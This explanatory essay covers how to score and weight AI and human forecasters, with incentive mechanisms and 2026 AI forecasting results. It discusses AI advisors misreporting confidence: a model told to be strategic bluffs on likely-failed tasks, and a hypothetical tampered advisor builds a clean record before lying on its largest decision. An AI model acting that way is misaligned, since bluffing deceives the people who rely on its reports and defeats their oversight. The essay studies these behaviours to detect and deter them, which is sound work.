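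A cleverer formula cannot completely solve the problem either. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest, meaning one that always picks the same winner from the same reports and outcomes, can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. A forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, but the contest has only a finite number of possible results, so some changes to a report do not affect who wins, and a forecaster loses nothing by making them.

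Some entrants optimise for the prize. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 US college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. In an interview, Landgraf described modelling the games, then modelling what competitors were likely to submit, and searching for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Competition also discourages forecasters from explaining their reasoning, because rivals can use it. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus left comments on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. A department that makes its advisors compete on rank may get fewer explanations it can check.

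Forecasters have less incentive to distort their forecasts when a tournament has more questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities faced 30 rivals. Honest forecasts put this forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two of the five answers raised that to 17.3%. With about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less.

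Exaggeration may help an organiser who only wants a combined forecast. In one model that Witkowski and colleagues cite, the simple average of strategic forecasts was more accurate than that of honest ones. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averaging and can take advantage of honest reports. The possible benefit doesn't apply to a department with one advisor, because it has no other forecasts to average.

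### Why the best forecaster often loses

The 13.5% in that simulation is not much higher than the 9.7% chance each entrant would have if three of the 31 were picked at random, so knowing the exact probabilities gave little advantage with five questions. Aldous (2021) also pointed out this problem in larger tournaments. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues explain in *WOMAC* (2025) that even when everyone is honest, weaker forecasters can finish ahead of the strongest because their errors happen to match the outcomes.

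A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a tournament has 100 questions, each as uncertain as a coin toss. One advisor knows this and always reports 50%. A hundred rivals know nothing, and each reports 30% or 70% at random on every question. To get a lower Brier loss than the informed advisor, a rival must lean the right way on at least 61 questions, which has a probability of 1.8%. The informed advisor would very likely beat any given rival, but the chance that at least one of the hundred finishes ahead of it is 83%.

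A score can be reliable for comparing two forecasters but unreliable for picking the best of many. More questions would solve this problem here, since with 1,000 coin tosses a rival would need more than 600 lucky guesses to win. A smaller field also helps. The informed advisor would finish behind at least one of ten such rivals only 16% of the time.

### A rule that rewarded early alarm

Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from its public platform, Good Judgment Open. In 2021 even forecasters who didn't care about rank had a reason to exaggerate there, because the platform's scoring rule was not proper, as Sempere and Lawsen proved. CSET-Foretell and other platforms built on the same software used the same rule.

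The flaw lay in how the rule treated questions that closed early. It averaged a forecaster's Brier loss over the days a question was open. Suppose a question is due to stay open for a year. The event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week, and if it doesn't happen then, it never will. A forecaster reports *p* for two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, the question closes and those two weeks make up the whole score, so the loss is (1 − *p*)². If it doesn't, the two weeks are only 2/52 of the score. The expected loss is

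0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* is 74%. The rule thus rewarded a forecaster who believed 10% for reporting 74%. The effect grows as the early period gets shorter. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, but their formula gives the lower figure.)

Sempere and Lawsen show that the crowd's initial probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office was far too high, as the rule would encourage, but they don't think anyone inflated it deliberately. Forecasters who treat their scores as feedback can learn to exaggerate without intending to or noticing the flaw in the rule, and a developer who tunes an AI system on such a score could teach it the same habit.

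The flaw doesn't fully explain the superforecasters' reputation. Sempere and Lawsen note that Good Judgment reports a lead of 35% to 72% over other research teams in the original tournament, and they estimate that exploiting an improper scoring rule might have accounted for 10% to 20%.

A purchasing department could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the supplier has a loan payment due on day 9 of the 90, with a 20% chance of defaulting then and no chance afterwards. If the department averages daily losses and closes the entry when the supplier defaults, an advisor that believes the chance is 20% does best by reporting 71% until day 9. Dividing the total loss by the planned 90 days, whether or not the supplier defaults, makes 20% the best report again. Scoring only the forecast that stands on one fixed day also works, as Metaculus does with the "spot" peer scores it uses to rank bots.

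### Choosing the winner by lottery

If no deterministic contest can fully reward honesty, an organiser can let chance decide the winner and use the scores to set the odds. Witkowski and colleagues call their version the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. For one question and *n* forecasters, each forecaster's chance of the prize is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

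where the score is 1 minus the Brier loss. These chances always add up to 100%. A forecaster's report affects only its own score in the formula, so the way to get the best chance of the prize is to get the best expected score, and a proper scoring rule makes that the honest report. This holds whatever the rivals say. It also holds for forecasters who dislike risk, because there is one prize and everyone prefers a higher chance of it.

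In the contest between ten advisors, exaggerating now lowers an advisor's chance of winning the contract. If an advisor believes 20% and reports 60%, its expected score drops by 0.16, so its chance falls from 10% to 8.4%. With several questions, ELF averages each forecaster's chances across them, and honest reporting is still the best strategy even when the outcomes are related.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the best forecaster often loses. A more accurate forecaster always has a better chance than a less accurate one, but with *n* forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/*n*. Among ten advisors, even one that is always certain and right has at most a 20% chance of winning. A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Its chance of selecting the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% as the number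 of questions grows, provided the outcomes are independent. Honest reporting is the best strategy under I-ELF only if forecasters also believe the outcomes are independent. Supplier defaults in a recession would violate both conditions.

Srinivasan and colleagues cite an analysis of how many questions each method needs to find the best of *n* forecasters. The number grows as log *n* for an ordinary contest among honest forecasters and as *n* log *n* for the lottery method. With 100 forecasters, that is an extra factor of about 100.

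Rare events make the lotteries still less informative. The advisor whose Brier loss was 0.0447 after the department corrected its labels would win each lottery about 50.14% of the time against the constant 5% baseline, whose loss was 0.0475. It would need roughly 90,000 independent suppliers for an 80% chance of winning more lotteries than the baseline. If the department added up the losses instead, the advisor would need about 200 suppliers for the same chance of having the lower total. Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no meaningful competition that had used ELF, and they blamed its randomness.

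### Scoring against the crowd instead of the outcome

Srinivasan and colleagues address the noise in the outcomes instead. If an event has a 5% chance of happening and it happens, a forecaster who said 6% takes a Brier loss of 0.88 despite being close to the true probability. They prove that, under fairly broad assumptions, a contest that scores forecasts against the true probabilities can pick its winner deterministically and still make honesty the best response to honest rivals. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so their mechanism, WOMAC (for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), estimates them.

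To score one advisor on one supplier, WOMAC sets aside that advisor's forecasts and that supplier's outcome. It finds the combination of the other advisors' forecasts that best matches the outcomes for all the other suppliers, then applies that combination to this supplier to get a standard. The advisor's loss is the squared distance between its forecast and the standard, and the advisor with the lowest total loss wins. A simple version uses the average forecast of the most accurate few per cent of entrants as the standard. If the standard in the example above were 4%, the forecaster who said 6% would have a loss of only 0.0004.

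On real forecasting data, WOMAC predicted forecasters' performance on held-out questions better than an ordinary contest did. Its effect on honesty is less certain because the proof covers only scoring against the true probabilities, and the mechanism is too complicated for a direct analysis of its incentives.

For the purchasing department, WOMAC has a more serious weakness. Suppose only one advisor has found the unpaid wages and reports 60%, while the others' forecasts combine to give 10%. That advisor takes a loss of 0.25 and a rival that said 10% takes almost none, even if the supplier then defaults. Because WOMAC scores each forecast against the other advisors' forecasts, it can penalise justified boldness, just as an overseer who distrusts every surprising claim would. It also assumes that forecasters' errors are independent. If most advisors run on the same AI model, the combined forecast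 will contain that model's mistakes, and an advisor that avoids them will lose points.

### Where AI forecasters stood in 2026

By the end of 2026, the best AI forecasters were about level with the best human ones in the main public comparisons. In Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against the ten bots that did best on separate qualifying questions. Each team's answer to a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that is the difference between assigning the right answer a probability of 50.13% and assigning it 50%. The table also uses Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* for the earlier intervals.

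| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – |

The summer result has a *p*-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. The improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be luck, but luck could easily explain the change between spring and summer 2026.

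The results for the top ten bots don't apply to the rest. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, about as badly as the best bots had done in 2024. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, produced similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. The institute warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time, and it planned to collect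 new human forecasts in the autumn. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the superforecasters in the comparison had worked largely alone and had barely updated their forecasts.

The more useful criticism for an overseer is that entrants could score well by copying a price they were given. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question ten days before their answers are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries on these questions with the market price on the due date. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. It is fairer to compare the entries with the older price, which the entrants had seen. Submitting that price unchanged would earn 70.9 on the benchmark's index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system.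 Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than the copied price.

### What a rank is worth to the department

An advisor's high rank may depend partly on access to prediction market prices, and no market quotes a price for the default of a small parts supplier, which the department needs to forecast. ForecastBench ran its own baseline models with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Those were simple models without search tools, and a good advisor would do better. But the gap is a reason for the department to ask a vendor how its system scored on questions where it had no crowd forecast to use.

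The difference between neighbouring ranks usually means little. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, the winner averaged 18.9 points per question, with a 95% interval of 15.2 to 22.6, and the tenth-place bot averaged 13.9, with an interval of 9.2 to 18.6. Ranks also change quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* found that only two of the top ten finishers in the spring Metaculus Cup, which had about 50 questions, were in the top ten partway through the summer one.

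A rank also applies to a whole system, while a vendor may be selling only the model inside it. The winning bot in spring 2026 ran several research tools in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus also entered 65 bots that gave different models the same simple prompt, and only one reached the top 20. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good supporting software helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. If the department's advisor runs on a model that did well in a tournament, but uses different tools and instructions, the rank does not apply to it.

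Even a rank for exactly the right system leaves out information the department needs. A rank only puts entrants in order, so it doesn't show whether the department should read the advisor's 60% as 60% or as 25%. A vendor could supply that information by releasing every forecast and outcome behind the rank. Forecasting elections and product launches in a tournament may also require different skills from reading a supplier's accounts. And the entrants gained from their position in a table, whereas the department's advisor gains when the department acts on its warnings, so honest behaviour in a tournament doesn't guarantee honest behaviour when advising the department.

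A good tournament rank is most useful before the advisor has a record with the department. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that tests of human forecasters' intelligence and thinking style helped predict accuracy when little past performance was available, and that past performance became the better guide as it accumulated. The department can likewise use a tournament result as a starting point. Suppose it would give an unknown advisor a 10% chance of being skilled at predicting defaults, and a high rank raises that to 30%. One correct bold warning, with the likelihood ratio of 12 from the earlier example, would then raise the probability to 84%, compared with 57% without the rank. If the advisor instead made two bold warnings about suppliers that survived, the probability would fall from 30% to 7%, which is below the 10% for an unknown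 advisor.

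## How an advisor that gains from being relied on distorts its reports

Economists have long studied advisors who gain from being believed, mostly professional forecasters. The economists' models apply to an AI advisor only if its reports respond to rewards the way a forecaster's do.

### Why an AI might act as if it wanted reliance

An AI system can distort its reports without wanting anything. Training makes a model more likely to give answers that earn high marks. If confident answers earn higher marks than the evidence justifies, the model will give more of them.

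Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how ordinary tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. In their comparison, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure outscores a similar model that signals its uncertainty and never states a falsehood. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

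Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) says that raters prefer answers that agree with them, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* says that this training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Rewarding agreement and rewarding confidence can favor different answers. If the buyers already think the supplier is sound, an advisor that has learned to agree will report close to 5%, even when its evidence supports 20%.

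Customers then choose among the finished models. Students in Price and Stone's experiments tended to favour the more extreme of two advisors. If customers do the same, vendors whose models exaggerate will win more contracts, even if nobody trained the models to exaggerate.

The evidence for these pressures varies. Simple arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under right-or-wrong grading, and models do guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. But grading isn't the only cause of such errors. Their paper proves that some arise when a model first learns from text, even if the text has no mistakes, and it cites methods used later in training that have reduced them. The effect of customers' choices is a conjecture.

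These pressures might lead an advisor to raise a default forecast so that the department calls a meeting, but this too is conjecture. A model that has learned to guess is overconfident, but it is strategic only if its reports change with the reward. The conjecture has some evidence behind it, since Arghal and colleagues cite a study in which models became manipulative when researchers optimised them on user feedback.

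### Shading towards the consensus, or away from it

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that a forecaster who wants to seem able may play a prediction down instead of exaggerating it. The forecasters in the paper predict a number, such as how many days late a shipment will be. Suppose shipments from similar suppliers arrive 10 days late on average, but the advisor's own data on this shipment point to 20 days. If the average and the data are equally reliable, the best forecast is 15 days, halfway between them.

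Suppose the department assumes that the advisor is honest and judges it by how accurate its private data turn out to be. If the advisor forecasts 15 days, the department can work out that its data pointed to 20. But the advisor expects a delay of about 15 days, so its data will probably look wrong by about 5 days. The advisor would seem better informed if the department thought its data had pointed to 15 days. An honest advisor with such data would forecast 12.5 days, so this advisor reports 12.5. The weight its report gives to its own data falls from one half to one quarter.

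Once the department expects shading, it can correct for it, and the advisor then has a reason to report something else. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the forecaster never reveals everything it knows in equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its behaviour. Vaguer reports are possible in equilibrium. For example, if delays and the errors in the advisor's data both have a standard deviation of 5 days, there is an equilibrium in which the advisor forecasts about 13 days when its data point to more than 10, and about 7 days otherwise. Each forecast is right on average, but the department can't tell data that point to 11 days from data that point to 20.

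A winner-take-all contest rewards exaggeration in this model too. Honest forecasts cluster around the 10-day average, so a forecaster who moves away from it has fewer rivals to share the prize with. Moving slightly beyond 15 days barely lowers the chance of being right, because that chance is nearly flat around its peak. With the same numbers and a very large field, the equilibrium forecast is 16.2 days. A forecaster judged on ability distorts in the opposite direction because it gains when its data seem close to the outcome, while a contestant gains from being right when few others are.

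The department can avoid both distortions by committing in advance to judge the advisor only by the size of its errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the advisor then does best by reporting honestly. An overseer who announces a scoring rule but later keeps whichever advisor seems more talented has not made that commitment.

Their result about shading also assumes that forecasters know no more about their own ability than the overseer does. Better-informed forecasters stray further from the average, so a forecaster who knows they are good has a reason to exaggerate in order to look well informed. A vendor that has privately tested its advisor on thousands of suppliers is in much the same position and can adjust how boldly the advisor reports.

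### What economists' careers show

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who wants to seem a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates the importance of private information. Later the manager becomes too conservative and won't change an investment when new information arrives. An advisor with the same incentives would make bold forecasts in its first months and then stick to them.

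Evidence from real forecasters doesn't settle who exaggerates most. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, the data were two decades of year-end forecasts in *Business Week*. But *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) tested an earlier version of Lamont's findings on another survey and contradicted them. It suggested that a difference in the surveys' methods could explain both results.

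Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory fits Lamont's pattern if forecasters learn how good they are over their careers, because they would then start out cautious and become bolder. Managers in Prendergast and Stole's model behave differently, partly because the market never sees the true state of the world and so judges them only by their decisions.

The general claim that concern for reputation distorts forecasts has better support. Gemmi and Valchev (2023) report evidence in *Biased Surveys* that strategic incentives bias surveys of professional forecasters. In the laboratory experiment that Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani report in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, people who wanted to seem well informed were more truthful when the state of the world was more uncertain. With a 5% baseline, the department is already fairly sure that any given supplier will survive, so an advisor protecting its reputation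 may withhold a real warning.

### A hostile advisor with a perfect record

The forecasters in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model care about their reputation but not about what anyone does with the forecast. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considers an advisor that may be a friend or an enemy, where the person being advised doesn't know which. The advisor can build credibility only by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend until it gains more by exploiting the trust it has built.

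Suppose someone has tampered with the advisor so that it secretly favours a rival supplier. A false report is worth $2,000 to the rival on a small contract and $300,000 on the largest one, and the department will drop the advisor after the first lie. The advisor does best by telling the truth about every small contract and lying about the largest, so the department would see a perfect record until its most important decision.

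Accurate reports are evidence of good intentions only if a hostile advisor might have lied in the same cases. If a hostile advisor would have lied about 10% of small contracts, ten truthful reports multiply the odds that the advisor is friendly by 2.9, but if it would never have lied about them, the reports leave the odds unchanged. A good record on small contracts is therefore a poor reason to let an advisor decide larger ones. The record may still show that the advisor is competent, which would make it more dangerous if it were hostile.

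### Keeping or dismissing an advisor that knows the rule

Another approach is to choose a rule for hiring or dismissing advisors that a bad advisor can't exploit. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, imagine a politician who watches a forecaster through one election campaign and then decides whether to hire the forecaster for the next. The forecaster may be good or bad and receives new, noisy evidence each period. The politician wants to hire only a good forecaster, but both kinds want the job.

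If the politician could see the evidence directly, she would look at its consistency as well as its accuracy, because a good forecaster's evidence tends to keep pointing the same way. She might even hire a forecaster whose evidence consistently pointed to the loser, since bad weather on election day can upset a sound prediction. But when she has to rely on the forecaster's reports, she learns nothing from their consistency, because anyone can repeat the same answer. Deb and colleagues prove that the best rule that doesn't involve chance is to take one prediction, at a well-chosen time, and hire the forecaster only if it comes true.

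That time may be well before the election. Suppose each piece of evidence points to the correct outcome 80% of the time for a good forecaster and 60% of the time for a bad one, and each forecaster predicts the outcome that most of their evidence favours.

| Pieces of evidence so far | Good forecaster is right | Bad forecaster is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
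| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
| 101 | almost 100% | 98% | 2 points |

Even a bad forecaster is nearly always right when there is enough evidence. A warning five days before a supplier defaults shows little of the advisor's skill if everyone can already see the missed payments. If the department prefers advisors that never change their minds, it gives them a reason to ignore new evidence.

The rule would work poorly for choosing an advisor on supplier defaults, because both good and bad advisors would predict survival for almost every supplier. Deb and colleagues acknowledge that when the starting odds are uneven, the best policy may be to hire everyone or no one. Their politician also sees only one outcome, while a department that scores probabilities for hundreds of suppliers has much more evidence.

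### When honesty and ability are both unknown

The Confidence Game, introduced earlier, has two rounds. In each round, a user either does a task herself or pays an agent to do it, without knowing how honest or able the agent is. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, then reports high or low confidence. Similarly, the department might check a supplier's accounts itself or leave the check to the advisor.

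In their experiments, Arghal and colleagues set the agent's success rate at 85% on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones. A completed task is worth 1 to the user. Doing it herself always works but costs 0.50, while delegating costs 0.10 whether or not the agent succeeds. She should therefore delegate when the chance of success is above 60%.

An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees, weighting each round by how much it cares about that round. The user has to delegate a task to see whether the agent succeeds.

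Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game. If the user believed that every agent told the truth, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck. A strategic agent could then give a high report on a hard task and collect the fee without harming its reputation.

How often strategic agents bluff depends on what they would lose by failing. When a user delegates only after a high report, they bluff on every hard task if her trust would survive a failure. If one failure would end her trust, they bluff every time only if they give the first round more than 46% of the weight, with these values. More patient agents bluff on only some hard tasks. They can't stop completely, because the user would then attribute failures to bad luck again, and bluffing would carry no penalty.

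A strategic agent under-reports its confidence in equilibrium only when the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest. She may then delegate after a low report but not after a high one. If the task is easy, the agent reports low confidence to get the work. If the task is hard, it sometimes reports high confidence to keep her from delegating and seeing a likely failure. This reversal can't happen when most agents are honest, because their high reports mean that the task is easy.

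### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent. They told it the rules, the user's current beliefs about it and its true chance of success, so a false report could not come from ignorance. They asked for 4,000 reports, covering 25 combinations of the user's beliefs and four weights on the first round.

The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had just learned it would probably fail. It almost never under-reported, claiming high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks. Where the equilibrium strategy is to bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on 72% of them. One reason was that it underestimated the user's trust. When the user was certain to delegate after a report of high confidence, the model put the chance at 68% on average. A model that estimated the user's trust more accurately would probably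 bluff more.

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chance of success. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions once on their own and once as part of the game, which produced 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Extra confidence in correct answers over wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
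| Correct when stated confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The game doubled the model's overconfidence, partly because the model's accuracy fell for reasons the researchers could not explain. The game also made the model's confidence a worse guide to which answers were right, and the model claimed complete certainty in 56% of its reports during the game.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose because of the reports in the first experiment. The possible gain from delegation is the difference between what she would earn with a perfectly honest agent and with no agent. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of that gain on average. If she knew how strategic agents report, she would recover less than a third of the loss. She couldn't recover the other 71% because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. Even if she knows that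 many high reports are bluffs, she can't tell which ones. If every agent were strategic, she would be better off using one only if at least 64% of them were able.

These figures don't predict how often a deployed advisor would lie. The researchers tested only one model, and they told it that it was strategic, that its aim was to maximise its payoff and that its reports need not be true. Its bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt. A formula stood in for the user. The 68% also depends on the assumption that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where about two thirds of the loss occurs. The experiments show that a model with this goal will misreport even when it knows the truth, but they don't show that ordinary training gives a model this goal.

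### Signs in the advisor's record

The department can check whether its advisor behaves like a strategic agent without knowing how the advisor was trained. Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory suggests first checking whether the advisor's forecasts are correlated with their errors, since honest forecasts are not. If its high forecasts tend to be too high and its low ones too low, the advisor is exaggerating. The opposite pattern indicates shading. Studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite found a strong pattern of exaggeration among professional forecasters. But an overconfident advisor would produce the same pattern as a strategic one.

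A strategic advisor's reports should become more extreme as the reward for reliance grows, whereas an advisor that simply misreads filings should misread them the same way whether or not anyone will act on its report. In the first experiment, the model's rate of bluffing rose by 15 percentage points when the weight on the first round's fee rose from 5% to 65%.

Suppose the department calls a meeting about any reported risk above 50% for some suppliers, but only files the report for others. If the advisor reports a risk above 50% for 45 of 500 suppliers in the first group and 15 of 500 in the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the department may have chosen the riskier suppliers for meetings. It can rule that out by assigning suppliers to the two groups at random and telling the advisor which group each one is in. An unusual number of reports just above 50%, with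 few just below, would also be suspicious.

The advisor may also give extreme reports more often when nobody will see the outcome. For example, the department may never learn what happened to a supplier it stopped using, so the advisor can report 95% without any risk to its score. This sign follows from the theory, but the experiments did not test it. A calibration check can't detect the problem because it needs outcomes, but the department can compare how often the advisor gives probabilities above 90% when the outcome will be visible and when it won't. It should compare similar suppliers, since it may have dropped some of them because the danger was obvious.

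An advisor could hide both signs by exaggerating every forecast equally. But it would then lose points on forecasts where it gained nothing from exaggerating, and the department could correct for the exaggeration as it would for stable overconfidence.

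## Updating influence so that exaggeration does not pay

Detecting that an advisor exaggerates strategically can take hundreds of forecasts, so the department could instead remove the reward for exaggerating. Suppose the advisor shapes its reports to raise its influence weight, perhaps because the vendor earns more when the weight rises and tunes the model accordingly. The department then needs a rule for updating the weight under which the advisor expects to gain most by reporting what it believes. Under Bayes' rule, the obvious candidate, the advisor can expect to gain more by misreporting.

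### How Bayesian reweighting rewards boldness

To reweight forecasters by Bayes' rule, the department multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This is sound inference if the reports are honest, but it gives forecasters a poor incentive to report honestly.

Suppose the advisor and a reference forecaster start with equal weight. The advisor believes an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the forecaster says 50%. If the advisor reports 90%, its new weight is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.643, if the event happens and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.167, if it doesn't. Given its 90% belief, its expected weight is 0.9 × 0.643 + 0.1 × 0.167, or 0.595. If it reports 100% instead, its new weight is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.667, if the event happens and zero if it doesn't, so its expected weight is 0.600. Claiming certainty therefore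 slightly raises the advisor's expected weight, even though one failure would permanently end its influence.

The temptation is much greater for an advisor with a tiny weight. The reference forecaster then holds nearly all the weight, so rescaling changes almost nothing. A report of *p* multiplies the advisor's weight by *p*/0.5 if the event happens and by (1 − *p*)/0.5 if it doesn't. An advisor that believes 60% therefore expects its weight to be multiplied by

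0.6 × 2*p* + 0.4 × 2(1 − *p*) = 0.8 + 0.4*p*

An honest report gives 1.04 and a report of 100% gives 1.20. Because the gain is linear in the report, the most extreme report is always best. New advisors usually start with small weights, so the incentive to exaggerate is strongest for the advisors the department knows least about.

An advisor with a tiny weight would be honest if it maximised the expected logarithm of its weight. The logarithm of the multiplier is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to the outcome, plus a term the advisor can't affect. The log score is proper, so honest predictions maximise its expected value. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so under this goal losing all weight would be infinitely bad. A vendor with many customers can survive losing a few of them and is more likely to care about its average weight across them.

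In the department's case, the advisor's best report can be higher or lower than its actual estimate, depending on its starting weight. Suppose the rival is the 5% baseline and the advisor estimates a supplier's risk at 20%. Its best report is about 58% if its starting weight is 10% and about 16% if its starting weight is 50%, so no fixed discount would correct for both.

### Why a proper score is not enough

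Multiplicative weights is a standard rule in computer science for weighting experts. After each outcome, the rule multiplies every expert's weight by 1 − η × loss, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The step size η (eta) sets how far a single outcome can move the weights. If the loss is a proper score, such as the Brier loss, one might expect honesty to be an expert's best policy.

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample. One expert believes that an event has a 50% chance, and all the others report 0%. If the event happens, the others all take the maximum loss and the total weight shrinks, so the same score gives the first expert a larger share of the weight than it would if the event didn't happen. The first expert therefore does better by reporting more than 50%. With ten experts of equal weight and η at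 0.2, its best report is about 54%, though this exaggeration raises its expected share only from 10.602% to 10.606%.

Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) explain in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* that the rescaling skews the incentive because it divides each expert's weight by the total, which depends on the outcome. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) assumed that experts care only about their weights before rescaling, and under that assumption honesty would be optimal. Freeman and colleagues reply that reputation is mostly relative, since doubling everyone's weight would leave everyone's influence unchanged.

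### The Weighted-Score Update

Their own rule, the Weighted-Score Update, needs no rescaling:

new weight = old weight × [1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)]

The idea comes from wagering mechanisms, which have forecasters bet on their forecasts and then redistribute the stakes according to how well each forecaster scored. Here, each advisor stakes a fraction η (at most 0.5) of its influence, or weight, on every forecast. The other advisors gain whatever one loses, so the weights still add up to one.

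An advisor that wants the highest expected weight after the next outcome does best by reporting what it believes. Its old weight was fixed before it reported, and its rivals' losses don't depend on what it says. Its report affects only its own loss, which appears twice in the formula, once directly and once as part of the average. Together, the two terms lower the new weight by η × old weight × (1 − old weight) for every unit of loss. The advisor's expected new weight is therefore a quantity it can't change minus a fixed positive multiple of its own expected loss. It maximises the weight by minimising that loss, which under a proper score means reporting its belief. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) gives the general method, which is to make the new weight a linear function of a bounded proper loss. The log loss doesn't qualify because it has no upper limit.

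In the first example, with η at 0.2, the reference forecaster's loss is always 0.25. If the advisor honestly reports 90%, its expected loss is 0.09 and its expected weight is 0.5080. Reporting 100% raises the expected loss to 0.10 and lowers the expected weight to 0.5075. The table compares the two rules in this example and in the department's case, where the advisor starts with a tenth of the weight and the baseline with the rest.

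| | Honest report | Exaggerated report |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes 90%, could say 100%** | | |
| Bayesian reweighting | 0.595 | 0.600 |
| Weighted-Score Update | 0.5080 | 0.5075 |
| **Believes 20%, could say 60%** | | |
| Bayesian reweighting | 0.130 | 0.150 |
| Weighted-Score Update | 0.1004 | 0.0975 |

The Weighted-Score Update rewards honest forecasts, but it shifts influence more slowly than Bayesian reweighting. The advisor whose corrected forecasts had a Brier loss 0.0028 lower than the baseline's would need about 130 suppliers to climb from a weight of 10% to 50% under Bayesian reweighting, and about 3,900 under the Weighted-Score Update with η at 0.2. The department can still use Bayes' rule for its private estimate of trust, as long as that estimate doesn't determine what the advisor gains.

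The proof also assumes that the advisor values every extra point of weight equally. If the department renews the contract only when the weight is above 50% at the end of the year, an advisor at 45% in December has a reason to gamble.

### What the department gives up in accuracy

Researchers judge such rules by regret, which is the overseer's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. Freeman and colleagues prove that with *K* experts and *T* forecasts, the Weighted-Score Update has regret of at most 2√(*T* ln *K*) if the experts start with equal weights and η is √(ln *K*/*T*). Because experts do best by reporting honestly, the bound applies to their beliefs as well as their reports. It also holds when the overseer takes a weighted average of the forecasts, provided the loss is convex, as the Brier loss is.

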